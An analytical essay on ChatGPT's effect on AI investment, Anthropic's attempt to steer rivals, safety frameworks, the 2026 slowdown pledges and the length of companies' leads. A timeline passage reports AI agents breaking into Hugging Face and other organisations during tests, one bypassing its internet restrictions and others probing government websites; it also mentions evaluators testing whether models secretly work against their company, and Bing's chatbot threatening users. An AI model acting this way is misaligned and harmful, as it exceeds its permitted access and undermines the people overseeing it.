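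Private investment in AI companies fell from about $103 billion in 2022 to $96 billion in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year, according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2024. Over the same period, funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, rose almost eightfold to $25 billion. Investors were moving money into generative AI from other kinds of AI at least as much as they were adding to the total.

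Spending on chips shows a clearer break. Nvidia's sales to data centres were $10.6 billion in the year to January 2022 and $15.0 billion in the following year, growth of 41 per cent. The year before that they had grown by 58 per cent. If growth had stayed between those rates, sales in the year to January 2024 would have been $21 billion to $24 billion. They were $47.5 billion, or about

47.5 − 22.5 = $25 billion

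above the earlier trend. Some of the extra went on higher prices while chips were scarce. GPT-4 and the image generators of 2022 also impressed buyers, so ChatGPT can't have all the credit.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train the largest models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and the pace did not clearly change after 2022. ChatGPT may have had no effect on this growth, or it may have helped bring in the money needed to sustain it. Training a model that kept up with this growth cost tens of millions of dollars in 2022 and hundreds of millions soon after.

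### Christiano and Habryka

The best-known estimates of how much ChatGPT sped up AI come from an argument on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss the risks of AI, in the comments on Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Christiano had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 and later ran the team that applied it to language models. His post defended that work against the charge that it had made AI more profitable and so hastened dangerous systems. His main critic was Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum. Each had something at stake, since Christiano was judging his own career and Habryka had been warning about this kind of work for two years.

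Habryka argued that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, and that its effect was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano at first called this unreasonable. He thought ChatGPT had such an impact because people had not noticed how good language models had become, and that they would have noticed no later than the release of GPT-4. He also objected that crediting $10 billion each to OpenAI, Google's decisions, GPT-3 and so on would soon add up to far more than the total investment.

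He later corrected that objection himself. Independent causes add up through their squares. If the ups and downs of AI investment have a standard deviation of $100 billion, then 100 separate causes could each move it by $10 billion, because

100 × 10² = 100²

Another commenter pointed out that shares of credit do not have to add up to 100 per cent. If a company needed both of its founders to succeed, all of its success depended on each of them.

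Habryka and Christiano disagreed less once Habryka explained that he was counting all investment in AI, including spending inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. He put the 2023 total at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was only 2 to 5 per cent of it. Christiano accepted that. He guessed that such an increase would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do, by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted a single year. Christiano wrote that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

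Habryka argued that the $10 billion should count for more. He thought much of it would go directly into the race for AGI, and that such money might do three to five times as much to bring AGI closer as ordinary AI spending. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had transformed competition between companies, and estimated a speedup of 8 to 16 weeks. Both men said they were guessing.

They also disagreed about how much ChatGPT owed to RLHF. Christiano thought the free and simple chat window mattered more, and that a model trained only to imitate good conversations would have done about as well. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 by imitation and text-davinci-003, released days before ChatGPT, with RLHF. Comparing the two is a rough test, and Christiano saw only modest differences. Habryka responded by pointing to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and threatened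 some of its first users. Relying on another forum member's guess that Microsoft had not used RLHF, he concluded that RLHF determined whether a chatbot could be sold at all. Others thought Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. If Habryka is right, fewer companies could have launched a ChatGPT of their own in late 2022 than the list of unreleased models suggests.

### Which assumption drives the estimate

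One can reconstruct the argument with a simple formula:

weeks gained = 52 × *s* × *m* × *e* × *y*

Here *s* is the extra money as a share of all AI investment, and *m* is how much more a dollar of it does for AGI than an average dollar. *e* is the percentage by which progress speeds up for each 1 per cent of extra money, and *y* is the number of years the extra spending lasts.

Take $10 billion out of $350 billion, the middle of Habryka's range, so *s* is about 0.029. Set *e* at 0.4, which allows for researchers getting in each other's way and roughly reproduces Christiano's figure of under a week for a single year's boost. The results in weeks are:

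| | Lasts 15 weeks | Lasts one year | Lasts three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra money does the same as other AI money (*m* = 1) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Extra money does four times as much (*m* = 4) | 0.7 | 2.4 | 7.1 |

The 15 weeks are the gap between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The first column applies if, as Christiano thought, GPT-4 would have prompted the same investment, so that without ChatGPT the extra spending would have arrived 15 weeks later. The third applies if the investment depended on a free chatbot going viral at that moment. The estimate changes about tenfold between those columns but only fourfold with different assumptions about where the money went, so it depends mostly on how soon something else would have prompted the investment without ChatGPT.

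The $10 billion is also uncertain, but it matters less. Habryka raised his view of ChatGPT's impact by half after the UBS estimate, quoted in the same thread, that it had reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023. That would turn 7.1 weeks into almost 11. Using the $25 billion of extra chip sales instead would give about 18. One commenter thought Habryka's total was far too high and guessed $50 billion for the big technology companies together. With that total, $10 billion is 20 per cent, and a one-year boost gains about four weeks even when *m* is 1. But the smaller total already leaves out money that was never going to AGI, so anyone who uses it should not also multiply by four.

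### Computing power or ideas

The formula hides a harder question in *e*, which is what extra money buys. Suppose first that AGI needs some fixed amount of computing power and arrives when a company can afford it. If the computing power available doubles every *D* months and a company gets a lasting increase of a fraction *x*, it reaches any given level earlier by

time gained = *D* × log₂(1 + *x*)

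At Epoch's rate of growth, the doubling time *D* is about five and a half months, so a lasting 10 per cent increase gains about three weeks. If budgets had been flat and only cheaper chips had raised the total, computing power would have doubled roughly every two and a half years, and the same increase would have gained four months. Extra spending therefore gains less time when budgets are already growing each year.

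If the date of AGI depends on chips and budgets, early chatbots do little to bring it forward, except by attracting money. They also let people see and study weaker systems sooner.

If progress depends on a series of ideas, each of which someone has to find and prove before others can build on it, then a step that comes two years early can bring every later step forward by up to two years. GPT-3 fits this description well, because it showed that greater size alone could improve a model a great deal, and rivals acted on that finding. ChatGPT taught researchers little except that the public wanted such a product, because OpenAI had published the main method behind it ten months earlier. OpenAI therefore influenced ideas mostly through its work in 2019 and 2020, and ChatGPT's effect came mostly through money.

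Companies with more money can also hire more researchers to come up with ideas, but new researchers take time to train and tend to work on the same problems. The race may even have slowed the flow of ideas. OpenAI withheld the size, data and training method of GPT-4, citing competition as well as safety, and other companies became more secretive too. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in a podcast in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years by ending open publication and leading everyone to work on language models. Six months later, an OpenAI model scored 76 per cent on a puzzle test that Chollet had designed to expose the weakness of such models. His estimate now looks much too large, but the effect he described is real, and the LessWrong estimates leave it out.

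AI models have improved since 2020 through both more computing power and better ideas. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and better ideas let them do more with the same computing power. Several companies reached GPT-3's level quickly once they had the chips, which suggests that computing power limited progress more than ideas did in those years. This favours the lower estimates of how much ChatGPT sped up AI.

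### Earlier attention from governments

OpenAI defended early release by arguing that society adapts better to a series of gradually improving systems than to one sudden leap. Christiano similarly argued that if companies hold back, they fall behind what the available chips allow and later catch up in a rush. He preferred that training a transformative system cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because at $1 billion a company could scale up much further very quickly. He also thought most useful safety research would happen on systems close to the dangerous ones.

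Public concern about AI grew soon after ChatGPT's release. In March 2023 thousands of people, including well-known researchers, signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training models stronger than GPT-4. In May the White House called in the heads of the main AI companies, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to the Senate. Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November and set up an institute that tests new models. European officials had proposed their AI Act in 2021 and were already discussing general-purpose systems in 2022, but the European Parliament wrote its rules for the models behind chatbots in the first half of 2023.

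ChatGPT's credit for the public debate, like its credit for the investment, depends on what would have happened without it. If GPT-4 would have alarmed legislators anyway, ChatGPT gave them 15 extra weeks. It would be inconsistent to count the whole debate as a benefit of the release while treating the investment as bound to happen. There is reason to expect a larger effect on the debate, though, because companies already building large models could carry on at nearly full speed without public excitement, while most politicians needed a product their voters were using before they took notice.

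The Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* argues that gradual release would mean waiting until society had adapted to one system before launching the next. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch the Bing chatbot in February 2023 and released GPT-4 in March, before anyone had adapted to ChatGPT. This is a good objection to OpenAI's schedule, but a weaker one to showing the public something in 2022, since governments can't respond to a system they have never heard of.

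### Manheim's world without the early laboratories

Manheim has also written an imagined history in which nobody worries early about AI and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never exist. He says none of it is evidence. In his story, Google still develops transformers through its work on translation. Cloud companies sell language models as dull office software, and most people first notice them in 2025. Nobody spends money training the models to please human judges, so customers learn to work around their faults.

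Then hobbyists train much larger models and find that they work significantly better, but they can't afford to go further, and the large companies quietly take the idea. By early 2027 those companies are spending billions of dollars on training, using chips several years better than those OpenAI used for GPT-4. Progress that took most of a decade in our world takes a couple of years in the scenario, where there are no safety teams, the public isn't worried, and no regulators are watching the chip supply. By 2027 AI reaches about the same level as in a well-known forecast for our own world, after a slower start and far faster progress at the end.

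The story assumes that computing power is what limits AI progress. In that case, if chips keep improving while nobody uses them for large models, a late starter can catch up quickly, and OpenAI's early bet spread the change over more years without moving the end date much. If progress is limited by ideas instead, late starters would still have to make the discoveries that our world made between 2019 and 2026, and more money would not produce them all at once.

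Two parts of Manheim's story look doubtful. First, the chips arrive without demand from language models, because a European supplier licenses its most advanced chip-making technology to several firms after a pandemic and an antitrust dispute. In reality, much of the money for recent chips came from companies training and running language models. Second, Google, Microsoft and Baidu ignore scaling for years. In reality, Baidu published scaling curves in 2017, and Google and Microsoft had built models with more than 10 billion parameters before GPT-3 appeared. Without OpenAI, large models would more likely have arrived a year or two later, from companies less interested in releasing them to the public.

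## Anthropic: whether a leading company can change AI's direction

Anthropic's founders meant to influence their rivals from the start, whereas Ford and Google did so as a by-product of selling something. They left OpenAI, where several of them had built GPT-3, and founded Anthropic in 2021 under Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and his sister Daniela, its president. They thought careless development of AI could end in catastrophe, and that a company building the same technology more carefully could lead others to do the same. By late 2026 Anthropic was among the strongest AI developers in the world, and its rivals had had five years to respond to its example.

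### The founding argument

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why a safety-minded company would build powerful models. Some dangers may appear only in systems near human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. One such method is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles. A laboratory far behind the leaders could not do this research. Anthropic acknowledged that research motivated by safety might hasten the release of dangerous technology, and said it generally didn't publish work that would make models more capable.

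The other half of the argument is that Anthropic can influence its competitors through what Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the "Race to the Top". Competitors can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and they have to match its practices to hire good engineers, who prefer a responsible employer. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that after a few recruits do so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

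He concedes that this works better for the company in the lead, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He claims only that the overall risk is lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist. That is true only if the harm rivals avoid by copying Anthropic outweighs the harm from a faster race plus the risk from Anthropic's own models, and nobody has measured any of these. The recruiting story comes from Amodei alone. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to say they came for its principles.

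### Karnofsky's careful laboratory and its critics

The fullest outside defence came from Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He was not neutral, since he is married to Daniela Amodei and joined Anthropic in 2025. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, Karnofsky (2023) lists a "successful, careful AI lab" as one of four ways to reduce the danger. Such a lab could pay for safety research, train people who later became influential elsewhere, and try out practices that others could copy much more easily than they could invent them. With a lead of several months, it could also use its own AI systems for safety work before anyone else had systems as good.

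Karnofsky thought such a laboratory would not have to speed up the race much, as long as it never released anything more advanced than its competitors already had. He called helping AI companies the riskiest item on his list. A company's leaders can always argue that they must move fast now to stay relevant and do good later, and outsiders have no reliable way to tell whether they mean it.

Critics replied that a strong competitor makes every company move faster. One guessed that Anthropic's existence had already brought advanced AI three to five months closer, mainly by pushing OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier. Karnofsky answered that launching a product some months early brings transformative AI forward by less than that. Christiano had made a similar argument about ChatGPT. Karnofsky also said he had worried more about this acceleration in mid-2022, before ChatGPT set off the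 race anyway.

The same critics argued more convincingly that a careful company is likely to oppose any rule that would slow it down soon, because it needs investors and staff, who will not stay with a company that says development should stop until somebody proves it safe. Andy Matuschak, in his notes on Anthropic's *Core Views*, made the related complaint that the company had not discussed its own incentives to accelerate or why other laboratories would pay attention to its safety work.

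In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky went further in Anthropic's defence. He said most developers do not secretly wish to slow down, and that if Anthropic withdrew, they would be delighted and would take its investors and much of its talent. He expected only a slight slowdown even if everyone who shared his worries left the industry.

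If rivals care as little about the risks as this defence assumes, they are unlikely to copy anything that requires much sacrifice. Karnofsky partly accepts this, and puts his hopes in safety measures that any company could easily adopt. His argument therefore implies that rivals will follow Anthropic's example when doing so is easy, but not when it requires much sacrifice.

His condition about releases did not last. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which beat GPT-4 on most of the tests Anthropic published. By September 2026 Karpf (2026) had written in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race.

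### How far safety frameworks spread

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, borrowing the idea from the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and listed the safeguards each level required. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with frameworks of their own:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
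| Published | September 2023 | December 2023 | May 2024 |
| Name | Responsible Scaling Policy | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Tests a model again when effective computing power grows | 4-fold | 2-fold | 6-fold |
| If safeguards are not good enough | Pause training | Don't release above "medium" risk or develop further above "high" | Hold release or development, or add more precise tests |

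Effective computing power includes gains from better algorithms as well as more chips. Three companies working separately would be unlikely to choose the same unusual trigger for testing, so there was clearly some imitation. OpenAI also promised to test twice as often as Anthropic as effective computing power grew, as one would expect in a race to the top.

But Anthropic had help with the idea from ARC Evals, the non-profit now called METR, which also urged other companies to adopt similar policies. In May 2023, researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere had proposed testing models for dangerous abilities. In July, seven companies promised the White House that they would allow outside testing of their models. Britain then asked six of them to publish their safety policies before its November summit, and by late October OpenAI said it was writing one. Frameworks of some kind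 would probably have appeared within a year without Anthropic, whose most distinctive contribution was its explicit promise to stop training.

Governments then spread the practice much further than imitation had. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks, and Meta published its own the following February. In September 2025 California made them compulsory for the largest developers. In 2023 Karnofsky had imagined this sequence, with a few companies adopting a loose voluntary standard and the government later copying it. He also warned that such a standard would be easy to game. Mowshowitz says Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy the California law and kept its own policy as the real one.

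Exceptions to safety policies spread too. In October 2024 Anthropic added a footnote saying it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI adopted a similar exception in April 2025. A leader's example can make it easier for others to loosen their rules, so a fair test of Anthropic's influence has to count both the safeguards and the exceptions that other companies adopted after it.

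### The promise to pause

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic instead promised to publish safety plans and regular risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

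The reasoning behind this is easy to reconstruct. Suppose the leading company stops for *P* months, while its nearest rival, *L* months behind, continues at the same speed. The next level of ability then arrives later by

delay = the smaller of *P* and *L*

If a company with a two-month lead pauses for six months, it delays that level of AI by two months and ends up four months behind. A company with no lead delays nothing by pausing, so if the formula is right, a company should pause only when it is ahead.

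The formula assumes, however, that the rival ignores the pause. Anthropic was founded on the opposite argument, that a leader's example changes what others do. By making a pause depend on its lead, Anthropic accepted that its example would not be enough to persuade rivals to take the most expensive safety measure. The change also suited Anthropic commercially, and a company that cared only about winning would have written the same exception.

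### The dispute with the Defense Department

In the same week, Anthropic refused to give up two other limits. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not agree to mass surveillance of Americans or to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's decision. It said current models were too unreliable for such weapons, but did not rule out allowing them later. The department set a deadline of 27 February. When it passed, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a measure normally aimed at foreign adversaries.

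That night OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department's classified networks. Sam Altman said OpenAI had the same two limits, but its contract allowed all lawful uses and relied on existing law and OpenAI's own technical controls to enforce the limits. Critics accused OpenAI of taking advantage of Anthropic's punishment. Within days Altman admitted the deal had looked opportunistic and sloppy, and OpenAI added wording against domestic surveillance. Its head of robotics resigned. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the department's terms, and Google reportedly signed a similar agreement in April.

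Anthropic had a real choice, because it could have signed as other companies did. Its refusal did not stop the department from getting the terms it wanted from other suppliers. The military had six months to replace Claude, which suggests that Anthropic's product was inconvenient to lose but not irreplaceable. The dispute did affect OpenAI's contract, since the wording changed only after staff and customers had compared the two companies. This is the mechanism Amodei describes, but it led to a clause about surveillance, not to a refusal by any large rival.

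The dispute went to court, where the first rulings conflicted, and it was still unresolved in July. Mukunda's column on the East India Company, also published by ThePrint as *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026), described Anthropic and the department as "at war" and said the military had reportedly used Anthropic's systems in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic objected to two uses of its models but had long been willing to supply the armed forces for others.

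### The 2026 calls to slow down

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them with the access of an employee, that democratic governments and industry together control the pace of AI, and that the United States seek agreement with China on safety. Anthropic committed to letting the evaluators in without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day, and Musk wrote "Dario is right" but made no comparable pledge. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, ETV Bharat reported. Karpf thought Amodei was the wrong person to make the proposal, because the head of the leading company should not decide how fast everybody goes.

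The order of events is the best guide to who influenced whom:

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into the AI company Hugging Face during a test |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models broke into three organisations during tests |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training |
| 31 August | Anthropic says it has paused some of its riskier training |
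| 12 September | Amodei's essay; Altman matches the pledge on evaluators |
| 25 September | By this date, OpenAI has paused more work on its most capable models |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord |
| 15 October | METR's team begins work inside Anthropic |
| 16 November | OpenAI signs agreements with four evaluators |
| 30 November | Anthropic says it has delayed training its next model |

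OpenAI's first pause came almost four weeks before Amodei's essay, so the essay can't have caused it. OpenAI's second pause followed the essay, but the Press Trust of India reported that an agent had bypassed the company's internet restrictions on 20 September. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Under either account, OpenAI was reacting to its own models' behavior. Anthropic's August pause likewise followed its own break-ins. Employees across the industry were also publicly calling for restraint, including in an open letter, which put pressure on every company.

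Amodei deserves more credit for the pledge on evaluators, because Altman made it in direct reply to him and the demand for employee-like access was new and specific. But some increase in access was likely anyway. OpenAI had already let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack in August, and European rules for the largest models encourage outside testing.

### What the companies carried out

Anthropic named its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, six days after the essay. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to spend at least $1 billion on this work over five years. It adds that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's team and named SecureBio, which works on biological risks, as another evaluator.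 METR will publish its assessments.

Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they examine. Accenture does not fit that rule well, because it has had a partnership with Anthropic since December 2025 to help businesses use Claude. METR is easier to trust because it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations.

OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the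 choice of evaluators but says they have less access than Altman promised. He thinks Anthropic has not fully delivered either, because both companies want to protect their trade secrets.

He also noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed that accord with Trump, promising internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei writes that it advocated steps similar to his own. The accord came 17 days after his essay but eleven weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and the government had its own reasons to act. Anthropic probably influenced the form of the evaluators' access, while the accord gave OpenAI a reason to carry out a weaker version.

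Rivals did much less to match Anthropic on speed. Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and the model's behaviour. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's proposals, reports that he called this delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. By the formula above, the delay can hold back the most advanced AI by six weeks at most, and by less if a competitor is less than six weeks behind. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

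Anthropic's own restraint was also incomplete. It released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in November before putting further general releases on hold, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones, about a sixth to a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require. The shorter wait is consistent with his argument that companies can't go much further alone, but it also makes the example he sets a mild one.

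METR, which did research inside Anthropic, concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's caveats that the gain may be limited to tasks that are easy to grade and that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress. The finding shows how much faster the company was moving when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, but it doesn't show that he broke a promise, because most of the period it covers came before his essay.

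Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. According to his statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic started this work with METR well before the September pledge. He also defended removing a lot of detail, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. Anthropic did give METR access, and few rivals would have let an outside group publish such a finding shortly before selling shares to the public. But the removals make METR's estimate harder to check.

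### Lobbying and the law

In his November essay, Amodei asks Congress to require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. He also proposes a limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement, and safety standards that companies must meet before advancing further. If Congress passed such a law, Anthropic's effect on AI's direction would no longer depend on rivals choosing to follow its example.

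Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, says Anthropic's lobbying contradicts this. He says in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) that its lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would override some state laws and limit the government's power to block dangerous models. This is the most damaging evidence against Anthropic's account, because lobbying for a strong law would be a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down alone. Bullock overstates his case when he says everything about its past lobbying fits a company trying to escape oversight, since Anthropic endorsed California's 2025 law and Amodei publicly opposed an attempt that year to stop states from regulating AI. But the California law mostly requires companies to disclose what they do, while the October draft would have restricted the government's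 power to stop them.

Other critics think Amodei's proposal would fail even if it passed. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so official approval could make unsafe development look safe. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban AI that surpasses human abilities. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam instead complained that Amodei had not said how to control the regulators, and that rules written for the largest companies would favour them.

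### Why such companies may drift toward profit

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way public companies gradually abandon their social aims. Suppose a bidder offers shareholders $10 a share above the market price, planning to raise profits by polluting. One shareholder with a single share would pay $1,000 to prevent the pollution but has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome. Refusing to sell is worth

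$1,000 × 1/10,000 = $0.10

to that shareholder, who therefore takes the $10. Managers who foresee this choose the profitable policy first, to keep bidders away.

OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to protect themselves by limiting their shareholders' power. OpenAI put a non-profit board in charge. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may legally weigh a social purpose against profit. It also created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold special shares that entitle them to elect a majority of the board. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (Harvard Law Review, 2025) argues that these arrangements guard against the wrong people. AI companies depend on a few skilled employees and on suppliers of computing power, and pay both partly in shares. The article calls these employees and suppliers "superstakeholders" because they want profit as much as any shareholder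 and can cripple the company by leaving.

The main example is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when the non-profit board dismissed Altman. He returned within days, after many employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power and had offered them all jobs. The employees also had a lot of money at stake. A share sale that closed three months later valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. The board had full legal power to dismiss Altman but couldn't enforce the dismissal without destroying the company.

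The article predicts the same outcome at Anthropic, which relies on Amazon and Google for money and computing power, and argues that the trust probably couldn't prevent it. Trustees serve only one-year terms, and only the company or large groups of shareholders can sue them. Shareholders might sue trustees who hurt profits, but they have little reason to sue trustees who allow something profitable but unsafe.

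The article suggests paying employees more shares if the company meets safety goals, or borrowing from lenders who accept less money back when it does. It acknowledges that safety is hard to measure, that some harms appear years after employees receive the shares, and that few lenders would accept such terms. It concludes that private arrangements can't replace government action if the public thinks AI is dangerous.

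Anthropic's record since then partly supports the theory. The theory predicts the weaker promise to pause and the October bill, but not the refusal of the Defense Department, which cost Anthropic government business and put its other customers at risk. The article assumes that employees paid in shares will press for profit, but many at Anthropic chose the company for its stated principles and would have objected to giving in. Employees with that much power can hold a company to its mission if they care about it, at least while they stay.

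Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, which also exposes it to the kind of pressure Hart and Zingales described. It had warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. The trust's special shares make a hostile takeover difficult, but under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent.

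## How long an AI company's lead lasts

Anthropic now promises to pause only if it has a significant lead, so its caution depends on how far ahead it is. Other kinds of influence also depend on the size of the lead. A three-month lead lets a company launch a product first, while a three-year lead could let it decide who gets the technology and on what terms. So far, leads in AI have lasted weeks or months, but some researchers expect them to last much longer once AI systems do most of the research that improves AI.

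### Leads before AI

Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, studied 46 major product innovations in the United States. The average time between a product's first sale and the arrival of competitors fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. Agarwal and Gort think the main reason is that knowledge and skills came to move more easily between firms, which reduced the first company's cost advantage. Growing markets also contributed to the decline.

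Their figures measure how long it takes for a competitor to appear, which can be much less time than it takes for one to catch up. Ford had dozens of competitors when it launched the Model T and still kept its cost lead for over a decade.

Being first also turns out to be a weak predictor of staying first. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, suspected that earlier studies had flattered pioneers because they asked surviving firms who had been first. In one widely used business database, 52 per cent of firms classed themselves as pioneers. Golder and Tellis instead went through hundreds of articles and books, looking for ones written when each product was new. In the 36 product categories where they could identify the first seller, 47 per cent of the pioneers had failed and only 11 per cent still led. Surviving pioneers held 19 per cent of their markets on average, so with the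 failures included the figure was

0.53 × 19% ≈ 10%

Earlier studies had put it at about 30 per cent. The median pioneer led for five years in categories that began after the Second World War.

The companies that led once a market began to grow quickly did far better than the pioneers. Only 8 per cent of these early leaders failed, and 53 per cent still led when Golder and Tellis checked. On average, they entered 13 years after the pioneer, or five years after it in the post-war categories. Kodak, one of these early leaders, entered the camera market 49 years after the daguerreotype. The Bell telephone company was a rare pioneer that kept its lead, but only after a patent settlement that cost it a fifth of its revenue for 17 years.

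These results depend on how a market is defined. Golder and Tellis count Xerox as a follower because 3M already sold a heat-based copier, but Xerox would be the pioneer if plain-paper copying were treated as a new market. They also measured market share, but a pioneer that failed after ten years may have made good money first.

By their definitions, OpenAI looks more like an early leader than a pioneer, because other chatbots were open to the public before ChatGPT, and early leaders have the better record. A company can also keep its customers for some time after it loses its technical lead. In late November 2025, Quartz (2025) reported that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, although Google had just released a model that many reviewers preferred.

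### Who has had the best model

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is a good public measure of technical leads in AI. Epoch AI builds it by combining scores from many tests, on the assumption that one general ability explains most of a model's results, much as an IQ test assumes about people. For each test, it fits a curve of roughly this form:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a* × (ECI − *b*)))

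Here *b* is the ECI at which a model gets half the marks, and *a* is how sharply scores rise around that point. If *b* is 150 and *a* is 0.2, a model at 140 should score 12 per cent and one at 160 should score 88 per cent. A test therefore gives little information about models far too weak or too strong for it, so the index must include tests of many difficulties to compare models released years apart.

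The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete with a 50% success rate. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year.

Epoch AI found that GPT-4 remained the top model for about a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the next longest lead, at a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and mid-2026. The median model led for about seven weeks.

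That count treats a company that replaces its own model as having lost the lead. Epoch AI has published the scores and release dates of the record-setting models, using data from 1 September 2026, and grouping them by company gives longer leads:

| Company | Leading models | Lead began | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 40 |
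| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | September 2024 | 200 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | o3 to GPT-5 Pro | April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro | December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 84 by 1 September |

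Between the releases of Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5, OpenAI held the top score for 668 of 831 days (80 per cent). Quartz's article, written during Google's 23 days in front, compared the race to musical chairs and suggested that OpenAI might end up without a seat. OpenAI was back in front within two weeks. Its rivals kept catching up, but for most of this period they did not stay ahead for long.

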